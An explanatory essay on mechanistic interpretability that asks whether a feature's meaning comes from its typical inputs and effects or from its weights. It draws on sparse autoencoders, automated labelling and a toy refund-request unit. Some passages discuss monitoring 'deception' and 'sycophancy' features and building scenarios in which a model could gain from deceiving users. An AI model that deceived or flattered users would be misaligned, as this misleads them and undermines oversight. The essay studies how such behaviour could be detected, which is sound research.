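# Whether typical or atypical contexts fix what a neural network feature means

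## What it means to say what a feature means

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple numerical units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. The people who build a network can therefore write down all of its arithmetic and still not know what any given part is for. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by studying how a network's internal activity and weights relate to its behaviour. In much of this work, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate an internal unit and gives the unit a label, such as "refund request" or "deception". Safety researchers would like to rely on such labels, for instance by watching the "deception" unit while a model works. Whether the labels are reliable enough for this depends on what makes a label correct.

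### Neurons, directions and latents

The simplest unit to label is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and every neuron has an activity level at every token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case as a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and that shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value.

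Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A small calculation in the paper shows that training can favour them. Take a model with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common, unrelated kinds of context, each followed by its own token: A, B, C or D. The model's loss, its penalty for poor prediction, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right token. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model predicts A perfectly but can only divide its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for a loss of ¾ · ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two kinds, the model always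 has two equally likely tokens to choose between, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

Another possible source of mixing is superposition. The hypothesis is that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own pattern of activity across many neurons, which works as long as few patterns are in use at once. If the activity of a layer's neurons is written as a list of numbers, each pattern is a fixed set of proportions among them, called a direction in activation space. If the hypothesis is right, a neuron seems to mix meanings because it takes part in many patterns, and one should label the patterns instead.

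To find the patterns, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few active units out of many. Each of these units is a latent. For a list of activations x, the SAE computes

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, fᵢ(x) is how active that latent is (itself a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, passed through ReLU), and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total activity of the latents, so that most of them are at zero on any one token. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in this way. One of the latents responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, a share that climbs from 25% where the latent is barely active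 to 98% where its activity exceeds 5. The neuron that most resembles it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody who looked at neurons alone would have found it.

Latents have problems too. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Which latents an SAE finds also depends on the text it is trained on. Researchers may also have dismissed neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model matches verbs to subjects, which is as compact an account as latents give. The puzzle about labels is the same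 for neurons, directions and latents, and the word "feature" covers all three.

### The feature and its content

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use it for a component inside the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The philosopher Iwan Williams had collected examples in an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, including a well-known paper that refers both to features that weights connect and to dog-related features that neurons recognise.

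Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is inside the network, where it has causes and effects and a researcher can set its value. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a refund request, and is usually outside the network. If "feature" is to mean only one of these, it should mean the vehicle, since researchers can set a feature to zero, which they can't do to a refund request. The label "refund request" then names the feature's content.

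Distinguishing a vehicle from its content raises the question of what connects them. Williams and colleagues ask the traditional version of this question, which is what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. In a network, a representation's content might depend on the inputs the vehicle responds to, the outputs it drives, the examples the network met in training, or the vehicle's relations to other representations. They leave the question open. Some of these answers allow for misrepresentation, in which a feature is active when what it represents is absent, and this counts as an error rather than a second meaning.

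Technical definitions of "feature" mostly do not help with this question. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and influences that concept's expression, so a unit that represents no concept is not a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of the activations a feature and hold that establishing its meaning takes further evidence. The second definition suits this report better because it does not assume an answer to what fixes a feature's meaning.

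### What turns a feature on, and what it does

A feature's input role is what makes it active, and its output role is what its activity changes later in the network and in the output. Researchers usually study the input role by collecting the texts on which the feature is most active, and they often have another language model write a label from those texts. Such a label may predict very well when the feature will be active on new text, but Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not confirm any causal role.

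To find a feature's output role, researchers have to intervene on the feature or calculate from the weights which logits it raises. A logit is the score a language model gives to a possible next token before the scores are converted to probabilities. Ablation sets a feature's activity to zero and measures what changes. Patching replaces the activity with a value taken from another input or chosen by the researcher. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activity from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", to see whether "Rome" displaces "Paris". This test identifies the components that carry the difference between the two prompts but misses whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Steering raises or lowers a feature's activity to change the model's behaviour.

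The two roles match in the Arabic-script latent. When Bricken and colleagues ablated it, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and when they held it at its highest observed value, the model produced text that fit their label. But they chose that latent because it was easy to analyse, and in many others the two roles match less well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, the two roles suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither suggests alone. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports another latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs that activate it.

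*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured the split across the layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each latent, the paper listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that the latent's direction most favours. A latent gets a high input score if the tokens that activate it are on its list, and a high output score if steering it makes the top tokens on the list more likely. Few latents scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, and output scores were high in the last third. One early latent, active on the word "primary", did nothing useful under moderate steering. Under strong steering, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though it were continuing from "primary". A late latent for "hair" steered the model into fluent sentences about hair, but its input score was zero because the tokens that activate it are not hair words.

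*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions of what activates a latent with descriptions of what it promotes, using 215 latents for which both were well supported. In 29.3% of cases the two descriptions expressed the same concept, as with a latent that responds to building materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7% they differed but were related, as with a latent that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". In the remaining 7% the researchers could find no connection, as with a latent that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The 63.7% figure depends on how finely concepts are divided, since a more lenient judge might count tourism and holiday destinations as the same concept. Even so, readers will often learn little about what a feature does from a one-phrase label based on the texts that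 activate it.

### A unit with two paths

In a real model nobody knows all the facts about a feature, which makes it hard to tell ignorance from a real disagreement about meaning. A made-up network removes the ignorance. Suppose a customer-service model contains the unit

h = ReLU(x₁ + 3·x₂)

where x₁ is 1 if the text contains a refund request and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if it contains a certain rare token. The token occurs only alongside refund requests, and in only 1 of every 10,000 contexts in which h is active (a context being the whole input, including the position in the text). Two things read h. One output takes it directly and makes the reply more polite the larger h is. The other reader is a second unit, u = ReLU(h − 2), which feeds a different part of the network.

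| Context | h | Push towards politeness | u | Share of contexts where h is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9,999 in 10,000 |
| Refund request with the rare token | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

A random sample of 1,000 active contexts has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 9.5%, of including one with the rare token. In about nine out of ten such samples, every context is a plain refund request with h = 1, so the label seems obvious. A 95% chance of including the token at least once requires a sample of about 30,000.

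A list of the strongest activations gives nearly the opposite impression. A corpus with 50,000 active contexts will contain about five with the rare token, and those five will top the list. In one of their methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the labelling model the top five sentences for each feature. Here all five would contain the token, and a labeller could easily take it to be the meaning of h. Some procedures add examples with lower activations, which would bring back the ordinary requests. If the corpus lacks the token, the list contains only plain refund requests, all with an activation of 1.

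Ablating h in an ordinary context removes 1 unit of politeness and leaves u at zero. In the rare context, it removes 4 units of politeness and reduces u from 2 to 0. Averaged over all active contexts, ablation reduces politeness by 1.0003 and u by 0.0002, so a researcher who reports averages will call h a politeness switch and dismiss the effect on u as noise.

Patching reveals the second path. Copying h's value of 4 from the rare context into an ordinary one raises u to 2, even though the text contains no rare token. Copying the ordinary value of 1 into the rare context reduces u to 0, even though the token is still there. So u responds to the size of h. The result of steering depends on how much is added to h. In an ordinary context, adding 1 only makes the reply more polite, adding 3 also activates u, and adding 10 raises u to 9, more than four times its value in any natural text.

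The weights fully specify both paths. They show that h takes in x₁ with weight 1 and x₂ with weight 3, and that u requires h to exceed 2. A reader can also work out from them that the token without a refund request, a case that never occurs, would give h = 3 and u = 1. But the weights don't show how often each path is used. They would be the same if the token appeared in half of all refund requests, and a reader who ranked the inputs by weight would put the token first.

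The example is artificial, but *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in Llama and GPT-2 models different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of one neuron's activity, much as the two kinds of context occupy h = 1 and h = 4. Bricken and colleagues argue that high activity matters most for interpretation because it has the largest effect on the output. In their one-layer model, that effect grows roughly in proportion to the activity. The effect of h does not, because above 2 the unit starts to do something it doesn't do at lower activity.

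We now know every fact about this network, but we still haven't settled how to label h. One could call h a refund feature that misfires, because the rare token drives it to four times its usual strength and sets off u. The customer is asking for a refund, though, so h is not active in error. One could also say that h has two meanings, one at strength 1 and another at strength 4, since the rest of the network responds differently to the two. Or one could say that h has no meaning and that only its wiring describes it. Which of these is right, and what makes it right?

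## The view that a feature means what it usually responds to and does

The simplest way to label h is by what it usually does, which is to respond to a refund request and make the reply more polite. On this view, those ordinary contexts fix h's content, and the label can leave out what happens with the rare token. More generally, a feature's content is whatever fits its typical role, meaning the input and output role it has in most contexts of a stated sample. The philosopher David Lewis identified pain in a similar way, by its typical causes and effects.

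A label of this kind lets people make predictions. Someone who knows only that h is a refund feature with a polite effect can predict that ablating it in the next context where it is active will make the reply slightly less polite and leave u unchanged. That prediction will be right 99.99% of the time. Predicting from the weights would be right every time, but nobody can read a large model's weights the way they can read two lines of arithmetic.

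The view also explains how a feature can be wrong. Suppose a feature in an image model is nearly always active on cats and occasionally on a fox in bad light. If typical role fixes content, the feature means "cat", and its response to the fox is an error because foxes are exceptions among the things that activate it. Without that assumption, one could say that the feature means "cat, or fox in bad light" and is never mistaken. The view has no obvious answer to the harder question of how rare something must be to count as an exception.

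### Words, brain cells and two principles

People already interpret signs and neurons in this way. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that the sign "+" means addition because of how a community uses it, and that certain neurons in the brain represent edges because of their causal connections with edges. One odd use of "+" does not change what the sign means, and one stray firing of an edge neuron does not change what the neuron represents.

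The two examples illustrate two principles that Chalmers finds in most philosophical theories of mental content. According to the information principle, a state represents X when it carries information about X, meaning that it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, a state represents X, roughly, when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. They correspond closely to a feature's input role and output role, respectively.

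Few philosophers think either principle is enough by itself. As Chalmers notes, information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several contents equally possible. Many recent theories therefore appeal to both, and the typical-role view does too.

Current methods rely on different principles. Probing relies on information. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from the model's activations and, if the classifier succeeds, concludes that the activations represent the property. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play Othello, where a probe could detect from the activations whether a black tile was on a given square. The objection to probing is that activations may carry information that the network never uses. The Othello researchers answered this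 objection by changing the activity from the "black" pattern to the "white" one, after which the network made moves that suited a white tile.

Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. A researcher gives a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupts the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restores the original activations one part at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Work on SAEs can draw on both principles. One latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge. Other bridges can also activate the latent. A defender of typical roles would treat these activations as exceptions if they are rare, and would otherwise change the label to "bridges".

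### How a language model writes and tests a label

A label that describes a feature's typical role predicts the feature's activity on new text, so a computer can check it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure for writing and checking such labels without a human reader, and most later work derives from it. GPT-4 read texts that activate a neuron in GPT-2, wrote a short explanation, and then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text.

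The procedure has four steps. The researchers first run the model over a large body of text and record where the feature is active. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the best-known later version, they used 10 million tokens. They then show some of the active contexts to a second language model, the explainer, which writes the label. In that version the explainer saw 40 extracts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. In the third step another model, the simulator, reads the label and some new texts and predicts how active the feature is at each token. The last step compares the predictions with the truth by means of the Pearson correlation:

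r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the true activity at token i, pᵢ is the predicted activity, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the test texts. This simulation score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activity and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number does not change the score, so a label can score well without indicating how strong the activity is.

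The vast majority of the first explanations scored badly. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. The scores were low partly because many neurons have no single typical role to describe. SAE latents get clearly higher scores.

Simulation is also expensive, and because most latents are inactive on nearly all text, predicting whether a latent is active at all matters more than predicting its exact strength. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* therefore tests labels with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a scoring model judges from the label whether the latent is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the scoring model judges whether they fit the label. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, fuzzing cost about $676 per 100,000 latents, against at least $3,600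 for simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings. The median label got a fuzzing score of about 0.76, while randomly assigned labels got 0.51, which is about chance.

Recent projects use variants of the same procedure. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by how strongly they activate a latent and adds a group of inactive documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a label of at most 20 words from a sample of all the groups, then predicts which group each of 50 documents came from. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true rankings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label latents from medical images, and a second copy of the model has to pick the right label out of five. This test is easier because the right label only has to fit better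 than four labels taken from other latents.

A high score may not show that the label is right, however. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 latents of GPT-2 small from the public website Neuronpedia. The software that built the test marked more tokens in inactive texts (3.6 on average) than in active ones (1.9). A rule that ignored the label and counted marks, after being given the number in the inactive texts, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of active texts accepted and the share of inactive texts rejected) of 0.969. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838. The original simulation test had a similar weakness. On 400 of the GPT-2 neurons, a rule that predicted full activity throughout the five strongest texts and none elsewhere had an average score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

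When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks did not reveal the answers, the score of the one original scorer that could be rerun changed by only 0.001, which suggests that it had not relied on the marks. Chen also cut new texts at random points, so that a token's position no longer hinted at its activity, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activity. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. The labels therefore carry information about when features are active, although they leave most of the variation unexplained. A defender of typical roles can rely on comparisons between real and shuffled labels, but not on a score by itself.

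### Labels based on what a feature promotes

All of these scores concern the input role. OpenAI acknowledges this in its summary with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score equally well either way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations by intervening on the neurons, and found little or no causal connection between the neurons and the concepts named, even for the highest-confidence explanations.

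Gur-Arieh and colleagues responded with two ways of writing labels from the output side. The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs only the weights. It takes the latent's direction v and computes

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step, and W is the table of weights that turns activations into logits. The result w has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers gave the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to an explainer model, which wrote the label. The other method, TokenChange, intervenes. It fixes the latent at a high value while the model reads 32 random extracts, averages the change in each token's logit, and gives the explainer the tokens that changed most.

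They compared these labels with ordinary ones in two tests. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

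On latents from Gemma 2's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, labels based on activating text passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj labels and 54.9% for TokenChange labels. Labels from activating text did better on the input test. The best results came from an explainer given both the activating texts and the TokenChange tokens, whose labels passed the input test 67% of the time and the output test 61.9% of the time. Adding the TokenChange tokens improved even the input score, which suggests that knowing what a feature does helps in working out what it responds to.

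The two kinds of label often agree. The researchers compared labels from activating text with VocabProj labels for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, such as political events and units of time. For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. Agreement is probably lower among all latents, since the sample contained only those with successful labels.

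A feature's effect on the model's output also matters in practice. Arad and colleagues found that steering worked two to three times better after they removed latents with low output scores.

Neither method quite measures a feature's typical output role, though. VocabProj measures only the feature's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers. TokenChange includes the later layers, but it forces the feature to a high value in random text, where the feature would usually be inactive. Applied to h, it might activate u in every extract and make a one-in-10,000 effect look normal. If effects vary between contexts, it is better to ablate the feature in ordinary contexts where it is already active.

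The output methods can also provide some information about "dead" latents, which are not active on any text in the sample and so have no typical role there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma 2 and built prompts from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in the network's other main type of layer. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the start-of-text marker followed by one token, which is an unusual input for a model. The experiment shows that some of these latents can be active, but not what they usually respond to.

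### Strong activations and typical ones

Much of the labelling meant to capture a feature's typical role starts from the texts that activate the feature most strongly. For h, those texts would all contain the rare token. The original tests had the same bias, because they mixed a feature's most strongly activating texts with random ones, and the feature is inactive on most random texts.

The effect on scores is easy to work out for h. Suppose that a simulator predicts 1 for every context that fits a label and 0 for every other context, and treat each context as a single item. The simulation scores of two candidate labels then depend on the test set:

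| Test set | "Refund request" | "Rare token" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 strongest contexts, 5 with no refund request | 1 | 1 |
| 5 strongest, 5 ordinary refund requests, 10 with no refund request | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 10 ordinary refund requests, 10 with no refund request | 1 | No score, because the predictions never vary |

The first set, which resembles the original tests, cannot separate the labels. On the second, "rare token" scores higher because the correlation gives most weight to the large values, even though that label misses half of the contexts in which h is active. On a yes-or-no test with the same set, "refund request" is right about all 20 contexts, for a balanced accuracy of 1, while "rare token" gets 0.75.

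The natural reply is to sample contexts from all levels of activity, both when writing the label and when testing it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* compared ways of choosing the contexts used to write labels for more than 500 latents. Each test used 100 inactive contexts and 100 active ones, with the active contexts ranked by strength and ten taken from each tenth of the ranking. Labels written from the strongest examples scored lower on average than labels written from a random sample of active contexts or a sample spread over all ten levels. Those written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive contexts, but they missed many of the weaker activations.

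The strongest examples can hide part of what a latent responds to. For one latent, those examples alone led the explainer to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A sample of the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But the broader sample can also lead to a worse label. For a latent that responds to food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a good label, with a detection score of 0.89, while the broader sample led to a vague label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54.

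A label can be too broad or too narrow in other ways. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every active context but also many inactive ones. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" covers only active contexts but leaves out those with "won't". Simulation scores tend to favour the broad label. A good test therefore needs inactive examples that resemble the active ones, such as "stop" in other phrases, because random text seldom contains the word.

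Broad sampling would give h the label that the typical-role view recommends, because even in the top tenth of the ranking only one context in a thousand contains the rare token. Finding the exception would require dividing the sample by activation size rather than by number of contexts, so that contexts with an activation of 4 were sampled as often as those with an activation of 1.

The view has more trouble with a feature whose weak activations outnumber its strong ones and have little to do with them. The Arabic-script latent comes close to this, since only a quarter of the tokens on which it is barely active are Arabic. If such weak activations were common enough, most active contexts would contain no Arabic, and "Arabic script" would be the wrong label by a strict count. Weighting each context by how much the feature affects the output there could avoid this, since weak activations often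 have very little effect. That seems sensible, but it changes the view, because "typical" would no longer mean "most frequent". For h, the rare context would count four times as much as an ordinary one, or more if u were included. The label would also still depend on the dataset the contexts come from.

### Evidence from behaviour

Activity and logits may not be enough to establish a feature's role, even in ordinary contexts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers must also watch what the whole model does in many settings. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it, as a lawyer may do during a trial with the claim that a client is innocent. Both states guide what a person says and have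 to fit with the person's other commitments, so a probe that tracks which statements a model treats as true could be detecting either. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes. A belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the stakes alone, while acceptance may vary with the stakes.

They support the argument with a case from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field, and adjust the field when another fish's signal interferes with it. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They did not realise until they watched fish catching prey that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produce signals over a small area. They then applied small-area signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

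The lesson fits the typical-role view well, since nobody could have known which signals were typical of prey without watching the fish hunt. It matters more for some labels than for others. A researcher can label a feature "refund request" without knowing whether the model believes that the customer wants a refund. That kind of knowledge matters for "deception", because a feature with that label might be active when the model reads about deception, suspects a user of it or deceives someone itself. Chalmers raises a similar doubt about a latent labelled "sycophancy" in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active when the model flatters people, but a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

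Friedman and Duede propose going beyond sampling more text by varying the prompts, the earlier conversation, the tools available to the model, and its training or standing instructions. A random sample includes each kind of situation about as often as it occurs, so it may contain almost no cases where deceiving a user would benefit the model. An experimenter who creates such cases learns more about a "deception" feature, but the results describe its typical role only if one decides to give those cases more weight than their frequency would.

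## The view that a feature's function lies in its wiring

A feature's wiring is the set of weights through which it reads from earlier parts of the network and writes to later ones. The main attraction of looking for a feature's function there is that the weights already determine what the feature would do in situations nobody has sampled. For example, they determine when a "deception" feature will become active and what it will then change, even if no experimenter has ever put the model in a position to gain from deceiving a user. On this view, the contexts in which researchers observe a feature are evidence about its function but do not define it.

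Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, made an early case for starting from the weights. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size, so no sample can cover them. Olah argues that considering only realistic inputs would not solve this, because they also vary in too many ways. Almost any object, for example, could enter a photograph from any side. People who reverse-engineer compiled software face the same difficulty and often succeed, because the program is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, though they may contain hundreds of billions of numbers.

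He also compares features to variables in a program. A reader learns little from the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, and that depends on how the rest of the program uses them. In the made-up customer-service network, this approach means describing h by the arithmetic that connects it to x₁, x₂, politeness and u. That description is correct in every context, with or without the rare token, whereas "refund request" is a convenient summary that is correct in most contexts.

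### Reading and writing vectors

Unlike h, a latent in a real model reads from thousands of numbers and writes to thousands more. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) proposes a way to interpret a latent without any sample of text. It treats latent i as a pair of vectors. The reading vector eᵢ holds the weights the SAE applies to the model's activations to compute how active the latent is. The writing vector dᵢ is the direction the latent contributes in proportion to its activity. Earlier work usually identified a latent with dᵢ alone. In the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the two vectors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they point the same way), which falls to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B they are further apart, so a latent's reading vector can't stand in for its writing vector.

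Liu and Deng then multiply these vectors by four tables of the model's own weights:

| What the calculation estimates | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Which input tokens activate the latent | eᵢ · E, where E holds the vector with which the model reads each token |
| Which output tokens the latent promotes | N(dᵢ) · U, where U turns activations into logits |
| What a position in the text looks for when the latent is active there | qᵢ = N(dᵢ) · Q, for each attention head |
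| How that position attracts attention from later ones | kᵢ = N(dᵢ) · K, for each attention head |

N is the rescaling that the model applies before each of these steps. The second calculation is essentially VocabProj. The last two concern attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query and a key for every position, and the better one position's query matches another's key, the more information the first takes from the second. For two latents, the match is

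sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. These calculations yield predictions, which Liu and Deng test by ablation. They take a text on which the latent has activity zᵢ, subtract zᵢdᵢ from the residual stream, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Any later change is then due to what the latent wrote. The test cannot check the predictions about which tokens activate a latent, because ablation only removes what the latent writes.

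Liu and Deng measured how many latents have a meaning at the level of tokens by looking at the ten tokens each latent promotes most. A latent passed if those tokens were similar in spelling, the model's vectors for them were similar, and the latent's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. The cut-off for each criterion was the median in a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. One latent that passed promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". On average across layers, 24.0% of latents passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

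Those percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. About half of the latents pass with cut-offs at the 25th percentile, and about a tenth pass at the 75th. The pattern across layers depends less on the cut-offs. In Gemma, many latents pass in the first layers, few in the middle and many again towards the end. Llama uses separate tables for the tokens it reads and the tokens it predicts. Its reading vectors match tokens in early layers, and its writing vectors match them in late layers. A meaningful latent can also fail. One that promotes "mortar" and "limestone" has an obvious theme, but the words aren't spelled alike.

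For the ablation test, Liu and Deng drew 100 passing latents from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama. They ran the model on the text that activates each latent most strongly, cut off at the point of peak activity, and measured how much ablating the latent changed the logit of the token it most promotes. As a control, they ablated a latent that had failed all three criteria but was active at the same position and had a writing vector of nearly the same length. Ablating the passing latent changed the logit more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 for passing latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls.

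This confirms that the effect calculated from the weights survives the later layers. It is weaker evidence that passing latents matter more than others, because the logit measured was that of the passing latent's own top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect. Liu and Deng also found that passing latents changed the predictions over the whole vocabulary more. But they matched only the length of dᵢ, whereas ablation removes zᵢdᵢ, and they chose a text that maximised zᵢ for the passing latent. Some of the gap may come from that choice. A defender of the wiring view can reply that a latent's direct effect on a logit should shrink roughly in proportion to its activity, so weaker contexts should give smaller effects in the same direction. That is plausible for direct effects but not for everything downstream, since u stays at zero until h exceeds 2.

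Some of the other latents seem to direct attention. Liu and Deng calculated how each latent, acting as a query, would divide its attention among all the latents in the same SAE acting as keys. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys receive more than 95% of that attention. Specialists make up 39.5% of latents in Gemma-2-2B, 53.8% in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama. A latent is a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Hubs make up 2.9%, 6.2% and 0.9% of latents in the same three models, respectively. Ablating a specialist changed its head's attention more than ablating a control did in 93% to 100% of pairs. For hubs the range was 88% to 98%, although removing a hub typically changed the average attention from later positions by only about a thousandth.

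A label written from activating text would not mention such a role. The results also match the known architecture of the models. In Gemma, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, as its layers alternate between attending to nearby text and attending to the whole text. Llama has no such alternation in either its layers or its number of specialists. However, the calculation makes each latent compete with 16,383 or 32,767 others, when only a few hundred might be active on a real text, and it leaves out attention beyond the next layer.

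### When a network implements a computation

So far the wiring has meant single connections. In Olah's analogy, though, a variable's meaning comes from its place in a whole program, and someone has to say when a network is running a given program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise condition. Their example is a task that psychologists set to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether the relation is the same in both pairs, so that "both match" and "both differ" count as yes. A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

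- B₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they differ.
- B₂ is 1 if the faces match and 0 if they differ.
- The answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that some part of a network's activity corresponds to B₂. A researcher shows the network two matching pairs and patches in that activity from a run in which the faces differed. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change from yes to no. In general, intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm:

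τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, for all the relevant interventions, changing the network and then translating its states into the algorithm's gives the same result as making the matching change to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues argue that a system must meet this condition to implement a computation.

The condition also provides a way to assign content. B₂ represents that the faces match because it carries that information, the output uses that information, and B₂ can be wrong. If a researcher sets B₂ to 0 while both faces are smiling, the network gives the wrong answer, as one would expect if it had misjudged the faces.

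Whether h meets the condition depends on which interventions the researcher makes. One possible algorithm has a single variable, R, which is 1 for a refund request and 0 otherwise. When R is 1, the algorithm adds 1 unit of politeness. If the researcher patches only between ordinary contexts, h behaves exactly like R. But patching in the value 4 from a context with the rare token adds 4 units of politeness and activates u, which R cannot account for. An algorithm that covers this case needs a variable with the values 0, 1 and 4. To also cover the token without a refund request, the variable needs the value 3 as well, and the algorithm then only restates the wiring.

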